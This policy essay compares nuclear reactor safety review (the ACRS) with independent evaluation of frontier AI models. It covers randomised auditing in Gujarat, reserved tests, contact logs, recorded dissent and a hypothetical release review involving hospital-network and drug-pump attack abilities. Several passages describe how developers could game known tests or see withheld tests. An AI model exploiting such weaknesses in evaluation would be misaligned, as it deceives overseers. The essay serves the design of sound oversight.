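NuScale Power applied for approval of a small reactor in December 2016. By 2020 the committee had discussed the design at 40 meetings and written 27 reports on it. In its final report that year, the committee concluded that the design was safe enough to build and run, but listed several potentially serious matters it wanted to look at again.

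One of these concerned boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water and absorbs neutrons, helping to keep the chain reaction shut down. If water with too little boron reaches the core after a shutdown, the reaction can restart. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a version that raised each module's output from 50 to 77 megawatts of electricity. The committee found that the company had changed the design to deal with these matters and had supplied a summary of tests on certain valves, and it then recommended approval.

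The committee probably deserves some credit for this, because the changes addressed the problems it had named. But NuScale was already redesigning the reactor for higher power, and nobody can say what the company would have changed without the committee's report.

Kairos Power's Hermes and Hermes 2 reactors, which share a design, better show how long each stage takes. Bowen and colleagues measured the time from when the NRC accepted each application.

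| | Hermes (permit in 2023) | Hermes 2 (permit in 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write the draft evaluation | 14.4 months | 8.7 months |
| Committee reports on the draft | 3.1 months | 1.4 months |
| Staff issue the final evaluation | 0.9 months | 2 days |
| Total time to the construction permit | about 24 months | about 14 months |

Small groups of committee members spent about 53 hours in meetings on Hermes and 19 on Hermes 2. The committee asked for no changes to either evaluation, but it listed new design features that the company would have to address before operating the reactors. The second review was faster because the staff and the committee already knew the design.

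### How often does the committee's advice change anything?

Some of its early advice reached well beyond the plant under review. In 1959 the committee would not accept an unusual reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. In 1964 it asked what would happen if pressure threw a control rod out of the core of the Connecticut Yankee reactor. Designers of other large reactors then changed their plans to prevent this or limit its effects. The same year it raised the danger of a tsunami at a proposed plant in Malibu, California, where consultants disagreed about how high the water might rise. (The Malibu plant was never built, largely because opponents challenged its earthquake protection.)

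The committee's more recent effects are smaller. It reviewed six early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there, and recommended action on only one, for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. It wanted the NRC's staff to be more explicit about the risk of explosions from transport accidents on the river. The staff asked the company for more information and analysis, and included the results in their final evaluation.

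By the committee's own count, the NRC had fully adopted or would fully adopt about 85% of its recommendations from the 2023 financial year, and would adopt the rest in part. A committee could achieve a rate that high either by giving good advice or by asking only for things the staff were happy to do. The figure also leaves out any effect the committee has before it meets. If staff write a more careful evaluation because they know outside experts will question it in public, the committee will have fewer recommendations to make.

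A better measure would be the number of serious faults the committee finds that the staff missed. Researchers could estimate this by giving both groups old applications with known problems, though they would have to disguise the applications so that people who know the industry's history wouldn't recognize them.

### Delay, duplication and a small profession

Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican who wants to limit the committee's role, argues that the committee made sense when the government had few nuclear experts of its own. Her office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* points out that the committee's work is in addition to the NRC's own review, and that the NRC now has plenty of technical expertise.

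The complaint about duplication is strongest for designs the NRC has already approved. Bowen and colleagues, who generally defend the committee, agree that some of these reviews add little. After reviewing eight routine licence renewals, the committee cut the time that staff and applicants spent with it on such reviews by two-thirds.

The argument is weaker for new designs. Many companies now want to cool reactors with sodium, helium or molten salt, and the NRC's staff have much less experience regulating such reactors. The agency is also losing expertise. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

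Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee has accounted for about 3% to 11% of the time it takes to license a new reactor. For combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, it accounted for 2.5 months of an average of 85. Its share was higher for Grand Gulf, at between 16% and 24%, but there it had found something to fix. A critic might want someone else to repeat the analysis, because one of the three authors, Richard Meserve, used to chair the NRC, and the team interviewed current and former committee members. However, the figures come from dates in public records, so they are fairly easy to check.

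These figures probably understate the burden, because they count time only from when the staff finish their draft. They leave out earlier meetings, of which one application in Texas had many, and the hours that staff and companies spend preparing. The committee's budget was $5.4 million in 2023, or about $245,000 per report, and Bowen and colleagues think the unrecorded costs to everyone else could be at least as large.

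Another worry is that the committee's members come from the profession they review. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a member appointed around the start of 2026 had spent seven years there and written some of its guidance on earthquakes. She is plainly qualified, but people with similar training may share the staff's blind spots. The committee's agreement with the staff would then be weaker evidence than it appears, much as EASA's first approval of the MAX added little to the FAA's. The committee partly makes up for this by hearing from outsiders. While it was reviewing the AP1000, a large Westinghouse reactor, an academic at Duke University raised several concerns. The committee examined one of them and explained why it thought Westinghouse's figures were cautious enough.

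### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations" (White House, 2025). He also told the committee to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Until then, the committee could investigate safety questions on its own initiative and reported regularly on the NRC's research.

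The committee has since shrunk from 14 members in 2017 to 12 in 2023 and nine over the past year. In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) invited applications for a seat, seeking someone who knew new reactor designs.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule to make the narrower role permanent. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that it will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. Under the rule, the NRC no longer has to send licence renewals to the committee. The committee also loses its reviews of NRC research, and its right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. Emergency planning outside the plant is now beyond its scope, although pressure from the committee in 1966 eventually led to federal requirements for emergency plans.

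The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it. Dropping routine renewals seems sensible, and the new minimum of seven members is some protection, since the law had set no minimum. But the savings are modest, which the NRC estimates by one method at about $390,000 a year, roughly 7% of the committee's 2023 cost.

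Congress may go further with Harshbarger's bill, which as introduced would have the committee review an application only when the NRC specifically asks, according to PolicySoup's *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*. Keith (2026) reports in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the House passed the bill in November 2026, and the Senate has yet to act. The bill caused the sharpest disagreement of six nuclear bills in a House subcommittee in July. Harshbarger promised to work with Democrats on their concerns, so the final wording may differ.

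Bowen and colleagues would also let the committee skip unnecessary reviews, but they want the committee to decide which ones. This difference matters a great deal in practice. The AEC consulted the committee about the Fermi reactor before any law required it to, and got an embarrassing answer. After an answer like that, an agency in a hurry to license reactors might not ask again.

Reactor developers may welcome all of this, but benefiting from it isn't evidence that they captured the NRC. The pressure has come from a president and members of Congress who want more reactors built quickly. Some senators are uneasy about the speed. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, they asked Nieh what part the review committee had played in 27 new sets of regulations and requested copies of his staff's formal objections.

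The 1957 law has limited the damage so far. The president could tell the NRC to shrink the committee to its legal minimum, but the law still requires the committee to report publicly on every application for a new power reactor.

### What gives a second reviewer its influence?

Publishing the committee's advice made the clearest difference in its history. The committee had no veto in 1956 and has none now, but in 1956 the AEC could approve the Fermi reactor while keeping the committee's doubts from the governor of the state where the company was building it. Regulators can still reject published advice, as the FDA did when it approved aducanumab against its advisers' public votes.

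An objection is harder to dismiss when the reply has to address its substance. If NRC staff answered an engineering argument with a point about procedure, as an FAA manager did over the MAX's rudder cable, they would have to publish that answer, and other engineers could see that it did not address the argument.

The second reviewer also needs evidence that hasn't been filtered by the first reviewer. The ACRS starts from the staff's draft, which will omit any hazard that both the staff and the developer have overlooked. But the committee can question the developer directly, and it can discuss trade secrets in closed sessions. Access is useful only to a reviewer with the time and curiosity to use it, since QinetiQ had a right to read the Nimrod reports but didn't read them.

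It probably also helps if the second body had no part in designing the plan, although the ACRS isn't completely separate from developers. It meets some designers before they apply, to learn about the design and identify topics for later, and several of the NuScale meetings were of this kind. These meetings are closer to commenting than to co-design. The FAA's advisory board on the MAX software was also new to the project, but it reported to the head of the service that had certified the aircraft. The ACRS has a better arrangement because it reports above the staff whose work it checks.

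Nobody has tested these features separately. Congress introduced several of them at once in 1957, so the history can't show how much each contributes or whether a committee with only two of them would be worth having.

### A second reviewer for AI models

An AI review body modeled on the ACRS would nearly always be too late if it waited for a finished evaluation before meeting. The ACRS took about six weeks to review Hermes 2 after the staff had finished their draft, even though it had reviewed the design the year before. Anthropic's two releases in September 2026 came three weeks apart.

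A second body could save time by examining one model and its safeguards in depth, then reviewing only the changes in later versions. The ACRS did this with the AP1000, a more powerful version of a reactor it had already reviewed. Most of its earlier findings still applied, but it needed 19 meetings to establish that, and several changes required new analysis. AI models are harder to review this way because a developer may not know what a new model has learned to do, whereas Westinghouse could list its changes to the reactor. The second body would therefore have to repeat a few tests for dangerous abilities on every new version instead of relying on the developer's list of changes.

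Part-time members could not do this alone. If 12 experts each worked 130 days a year, as ACRS members may, they would have 1,560 days in total. If developers released 30 important models a year, the panel would have 52 days for each, or a little over four per member. It could spend 150 days on each of the six most worrying models, which would leave about 27 for each of the others. The panel would need full-time staff to follow the tests as they happen. It should also choose the six models itself, since a developer or a testing institute would be tempted to choose ones that are likely to do well.

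The panel should also receive the testers' raw results and every draft of their report, from before and after the developer's comments, so that it can ask why a finding disappeared. Developers would object to sharing so much, with some justification, but the ACRS has handled confidential designs in closed sessions for years.

The second panel could publish its letter on the day the model is released, even if it could report only that it had four days and did not examine the model's ability to attack computer networks. The testing institute might then have a week to reply. A letter published after the release is still useful if the company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can restrict or withdraw the model quickly. If anyone can download the model, the company can't take those copies back, so the panel should give priority to reviewing such models.

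A duty to publish would have to be in law, because otherwise officials could tell the panel to stop, as they told CAISSI. The panel's members should also come from more than one profession, because a panel of only AI researchers would have much the same ties to developers as the testers it was checking. Hospital managers, bank security staff and accident investigators know less about how models work, but they are more likely to ask about a hazard that isn't on the list.

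## How could a testing institute help plan a review and still judge it independently?

A second panel sees a testing institute's mistakes only after they happen. The institute can prevent some of them through how it plans tests, chooses judges and gets its funding. It needs several precautions because reviewers can fail for different reasons.

| What weakens the judgement | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
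| Reviewers grow attached to their own plan | Some of the escalation experiments | Separate planning and judging teams |
| They feel bound by a promise | The pressure on the FDA over Amarin's trial | An agreement that fixes methods but never the verdict |
| The product changes after the agreement | MCAS | Named changes that reopen the plan |
| Everyone looks only where the plan points | The FAA and EASA on the 737 MAX | Reserved tests, which the developer does not see until the reviewer runs them |
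| Informal contact leaves no trace | Aducanumab | A log of contacts |
| Managers overrule or exclude specialists | The rudder cable and aducanumab | Recorded dissent |
| The developer influences what the public reads | The report on the Hugging Face attack | Publication rights with visible redactions |
| The reviewer fears losing money or access | Evaluators who depend on AI companies | Funding and access that the developer can't withdraw |

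Economists have tested independent funding, together with repeat checks, on hundreds of factories in India. The evidence for the other safeguards is much thinner.

### Random auditors and a central pool in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state certified the auditors, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which for most of them was less than the measurements alone should have cost, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

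Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for this type of audit. They left 240 plants under the old system and assigned 233 at random to a new one with four parts:

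- the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew this could happen;
- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

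Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust in the air. When the engineers remeasured, 59% of readings were over the limit. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but only 19% of the remeasured readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5% under the new system.

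In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where they were paid a fixed fee and faced rechecks than at their other plants, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Capping the very highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an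 honest report because the regulator mostly saved closures and power cuts for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, if the auditor's fee were fixed but nobody rechecked the audits, a plant could still secretly pay the auditor extra.

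Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). It is a little worrying that, as of 2019, the state had not introduced the on-site rechecks. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been an obstacle.

### Which parts suit a handful of AI developers?

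Rechecking is the safeguard that carries over best to AI testing. Two testers who had no part in an evaluation could rerun a random fifth of it on a saved copy of the same model. Suppose someone has slanted 5 of 40 results and the testers rerun 8. The chance that they pick at least one slanted result is 1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about 69%. A model can answer the same task differently each time, so they would have to run each task repeatedly before accusing anyone. They would also need the developer to keep the tested version available.

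Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only five organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and two of them have a conflict of interest, three are left and the developer has a good chance of guessing which one it will get. Each new evaluator also has to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where there is a lot to learn. An institute could instead draw individual judges at random from its own staff, so that neither a manager nor the developer can pick a sympathetic one.

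Paying testers for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their results with. Engineers can measure smoke a second time, but nobody can measure whether a model will deceive its users next year. A bonus for accuracy might work for tasks with a clear score, but for other tasks it would probably reward testers for agreeing with whoever rechecked their work.

The improvement in the plants' behaviour may not carry over to AI developers at all. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and in the year before the study it had done so to about 10% of the plants that submitted audits. UK AISI and CAISI have no such power, so more accurate reports from them would expose a developer to little more than embarrassment.

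The experiment also did not test co-design, because Gujarat's auditors followed a fixed procedure that the plants had not helped them write. The results are strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays a reviewer, but they don't show whether reviewers are too lenient toward plans they helped write.

Duflo and colleagues accept the theory that evaluators in a small market have a reason to be honest, because each has a valuable reputation to lose, but they doubt that this is enough without regulation. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

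### Money and access that a developer can't take back

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fee on AI companies, paid into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. A company could object to an evaluator that lacked skill or had a documented conflict of interest, but it could not pick its own.

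A fund paid for by compulsory fees needs a law and a new body to run it. Companies can also lobby over time for a low fee. Voluntary funds are weaker still. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board that hears appeals against its decisions on users' posts, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. Compulsory funding does not guarantee independence either. American drug companies have paid for the FDA's reviews through compulsory fees since 1992, and the agency still approved aducanumab over the objections of its statisticians.

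UK AISI and CAISSI already have public money, so their weak point is access to models. Adan and colleagues treat a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider can't withdraw it at will. By this standard, a fixed-term research grant qualifies, free computing credits from a provider only partly qualify, and access to unreleased models under a voluntary agreement doesn't. A contract covering every major release for two years would help, but a company could still hand over each model at the last minute. A legal right of access would be better, but it would protect the institute only from developers, and CAISSI's experience shows that politicians can silence an institute even when developers don't interfere.

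### Planning without promising a result

The simplest way to protect the judgement is to give it to people who did not write the plan. In the pump example, Maria Lund would design the mock ward test and two colleagues would decide whether the pump is safe enough. The colleagues would need time to learn about the pump, and they would lack some of what Lund knows, such as why the nurses must be new to it. She could explain this in writing, so that others can see whether she is informing the judges or persuading them. The separation is easy to evade if Lund and the judges discuss the pump informally or if her manager picks them. The evidence for separating the roles is modest, because the experiments on replacing a decision-maker gave mixed results.

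Reviewers who did not help with the plan can still miss hazards that it leaves out. To reduce this risk, one of them could study the product and list the hazards she expects before reading the plan. This takes about a day, and nobody has tested it on safety reviewers.

An institute can also agree with the developer that a test is worth running, how many attempts the model gets and how to score them, but it should not agree that a certain score means the model is safe. ONR works roughly like this, since it agrees what a review will cover but its approval doesn't bind anyone. This gives developers less certainty, and some will see less point in consulting the institute. A developer could also get round the limit by announcing that its model "passed the government's test", so the institute could reserve the right to correct such claims in public. The only evidence that this approach protects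 judgement comes from practice. The FDA had to go back on its written agreement with Amarin to get out of it.

Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators record the plan before testing starts, then document and justify every change. Reports would separate the results of planned tests from anything the testers found while exploring. This record makes it harder for either side to choose the analysis after seeing the data, as the FDA and Biogen were in a position to do with aducanumab.

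Some changes should reopen the plan automatically. These might include further training, a new tool connected to the model, weaker safeguards, or a high score on a quick test of an ability the plan does not cover. The developer would have to report the first three, and the institute could check the fourth itself. Responding to any trigger takes time, and sensitive triggers will produce false alarms.

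A developer could also split a large change into small ones. Suppose the plan must be reopened when a model's success rate rises by 5 percentage points. If the institute compared each version only with the one before, five updates of 4 points each would raise the rate by 20 points without triggering a review of the plan. The institute should instead compare every version with the one in the plan. The 737 MAX shows why a trigger is needed, but one might not have worked there, because it would still have relied on Boeing to report that it had made MCAS stronger.

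### Tests the developer has not seen

A developer that knows every test can train its model to pass them without making the model safer. This may happen unintentionally if engineers use the agreed tasks to measure their progress. The institute can guard against this by withholding some tests from the developer, and it can use those tests to examine hazards that nobody mentioned in the planning meetings.

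Reserved tests have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Testers have to write them without the developer's advice, so some will be poor. Lund, for example, might have reserved a test in which she unplugs the sensor, because she hadn't learned that real sensors drift. And if a test runs on the developer's computers, the company can read it in its logs afterwards, so the institute should treat the test as used up. A developer determined to cheat could read it while it is running.

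The closest evidence comes from the unannounced visits in Gujarat. Auditors had to arrange their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for that day, but the engineers who rechecked the plants came without warning. The plants still knew which pollutants the engineers would measure, so the experiment supports unannounced testing more than it supports keeping the contents of a test secret.

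An institute can use the same idea on its own staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work to check their skill, and the institute could give some of these cases a fault outside the agreed plan.

### Leaving a record

Keeping a log of contacts takes little time. The FDA and Biogen had at least 115 substantive contacts in a year, and at 15 minutes each, logging them would have taken about 29 hours. The institute should keep the log itself instead of leaving it to the developer, as happened when Biogen took the minutes of its joint working group with the FDA. Each entry should record what each side asked for, because a later reader would learn nothing useful from "discussed test plan". No study shows that logs change decisions, and people can still leave out conversations they have in a corridor. They may also speak less frankly if they know that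 others will read the log, which would do harm if an engineer kept quiet about a fault.

Recorded dissent may not change a decision, as the approval of aducanumab showed, but outsiders can at least learn from it that the experts disagreed, and why. Managers could prevent this by removing sceptics before the decision, so anyone who worked on an evaluation should keep the right to add a dissent even after leaving the team. The institute should have to answer the substance of the objection. One drawback is that a developer can quote a lenient tester's dissent against a critical report. Another is that dissenters may harm their careers, and a rule against retaliation can't fully prevent that.

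Publication rights matter most when the findings are bad. The embedded contracts at OpenAI let some evaluators show where a redaction affects a conclusion, and a government institute could ask for at least as much. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding data. A company that refused a request for information could offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would decide whether the alternative was good enough. Unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record.

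An institute that insists on such terms may lose access, since a company with a choice can prefer an evaluator that asks for less. The company can also delay its comments until it has released the model, so the agreement should set a deadline for them. The best evidence that publication gives a reviewer more influence is the history of the ACRS, which is only one case.

### Who do the new laws bind?

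Several governments have begun to write rules for independent evaluation, but some of these rules bind evaluators and not developers.

| | Status | Does it bind the developer? | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state can designate qualified evaluators |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
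| FRONTIER AI Act (US) | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | It would bind very large frontier developers | An assessment every six months by a licensed evaluator |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, if it provides a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission can evaluate the model itself |

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets an organisation become an independent verification organization if it shows a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. California Assembly's *SB 813*, which analyses an earlier version of the law, describes two kinds of audit: checks that an AI system complies with state law, and assessments against an advanced safety standard. Developers do not have to commission either kind. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.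 Connecticut is also running a voluntary pilot, but companies there have a reason to take part because those that pass can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit.

Illinois's law has more force because it requires large developers to have their assessments of catastrophic risk audited. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't specify who approves them. Much will depend on who selects and pays them. Gujarat's plants also had to submit an audit every year, but until the reform, the auditors they paid gave them the readings they wanted.

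The FRONTIER AI Act would add a licence from the Department of Commerce. Licensing would keep out incompetent reviewers, but Gujarat's auditors were certified and still weren't independent. Assessments could also fall behind releases. Leading AI companies release a model about every two months on average, so a company could release three between assessments.

The EU comes closest to having access that a developer can't withdraw. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access, including to source code. A company that refuses can be fined. But the power is meant for checking compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or for investigating serious risks across the EU. It isn't a right to test every model before release, and the British and American institutes can't use it.

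A legal duty to undergo evaluation also leaves open what should happen after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could find many problems with a model that fall short of that threshold.

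### One release in eight weeks

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in eight weeks and gives a testing institute access to it now. The institute can't block the release.

| Weeks | Work | People | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning team agrees claims, tests and triggers with the developer | 4 | 20 |
| 1–2 | A separate pair writes reserved tests and has no contact with the developer | 2 | 20 |
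| 2–4 | Testers run the agreed tests | 5 | 75 |
| 5 | The planning team amends the plan in three days | the same 4 | 12 |
| 5–6 | Testers repeat the old tests on the new version and run the new and reserved ones | the same 5 | 50 |
| 7 | Fresh judges reach a conclusion | 3 | 15 |
| 7 | A pair reruns a random fifth of the tests | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | A second body examines the raw results and writes a public letter | 4 | 20 |
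| | Total | 20 | 222 |

The plan contains three claims: that the model gives an amateur little help in breaking into a hospital's network, that the safeguards resist common tricks, and that the company's monitoring would detect an attack. The institute will test the first claim with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each. The two sides agree that a score above 8 would be alarming, and they write in the plan that a lower score doesn't mean the model is safe.

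By the end of week 4, the model has completed 6 of the 40 tasks. In week 5, the developer supplies a version with further training, and a quick test shows that it can find unknown flaws in drug pump software, which the plan doesn't cover. Both the training and the test result are on the list of triggers for reopening the plan. The planning team adds ten pump tasks, while the testers start repeating the old tasks on the new version.

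The new version completes 7 of the original 40 tasks, still below the agreed figure of 8, but it also completes 6 of the 10 pump tasks. In week 7, three judges, drawn at random from staff who had no part in the planning or testing, read the results. One had studied the model before seeing the plan and had listed hospital equipment as a hazard. Two judges conclude that the first claim no longer holds, because an amateur could attack the hospital through its pumps. The third thinks the simulated pumps were unrealistically easy to attack and records a dissent. The developer correctly points out that its model stayed below 8, but the institute never promised to treat that as a pass.

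The developer reads the draft at the start of week 8 and has two days to comment. It asks the institute to remove the details of the flaws, and the institute agrees but marks where it removed them. The developer also asks the institute to change "substantial help" to "limited help". The institute refuses, and both requests go into the log. The second body has the raw results and both drafts. Its letter supports the majority but criticises the institute for having only ten pump tasks. The developer can still release the model on Friday, though hospitals now know to update their pumps first.

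Reserved tests, fresh judges, reruns and the second body take 65 of the 222 person-days, or about 29%. Independence adds slightly less than that, because somebody would have to reach a conclusion anyway. The institute supplies 202 of the 222 days itself. If four developers each released six models a year, it would need about 22 full-time staff, each working 220 days a year. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it could manage that if these three claims were all it had to test.

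### If there are only two weeks

With ten working days, the institute has to cut the work to about a fifth.

| | Eight weeks | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 32 person-days | 4, adapting the plan for the developer's last model |
| Reserved tests | 20, to write new ones | None, using unspent tests from a store |
| Testing | 125, on three claims | 30, on the hospital claim only |
| Judging | 15 | 6 |
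| Reruns | 10 | None before release |
| Second body | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 222 | 44 |

The planning team works on day 1, the testers on days 2 to 7, the judges on days 8 and 9, and the second body on day 10. The institute drops the claims about safeguards and monitoring. It postpones the reruns until after the release, when they are still worthwhile if the developer has saved the tested version. The second body has time to check one important result and list what nobody examined.

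Fresh judges are worth keeping because they take only six person-days, and so are the log, the right to dissent and the right to publish, which take hardly any time. The institute should also keep the triggers and accept an incomplete result, even though reopening the plan on day 6 would leave no time to finish anything. If someone discovered the model's skill with drug pumps that day, the testers could confirm that it was real but not measure its extent. The institute would then report "insufficient evidence" about the pumps and the two untested claims, and give the developer's two-week deadline as the reason.
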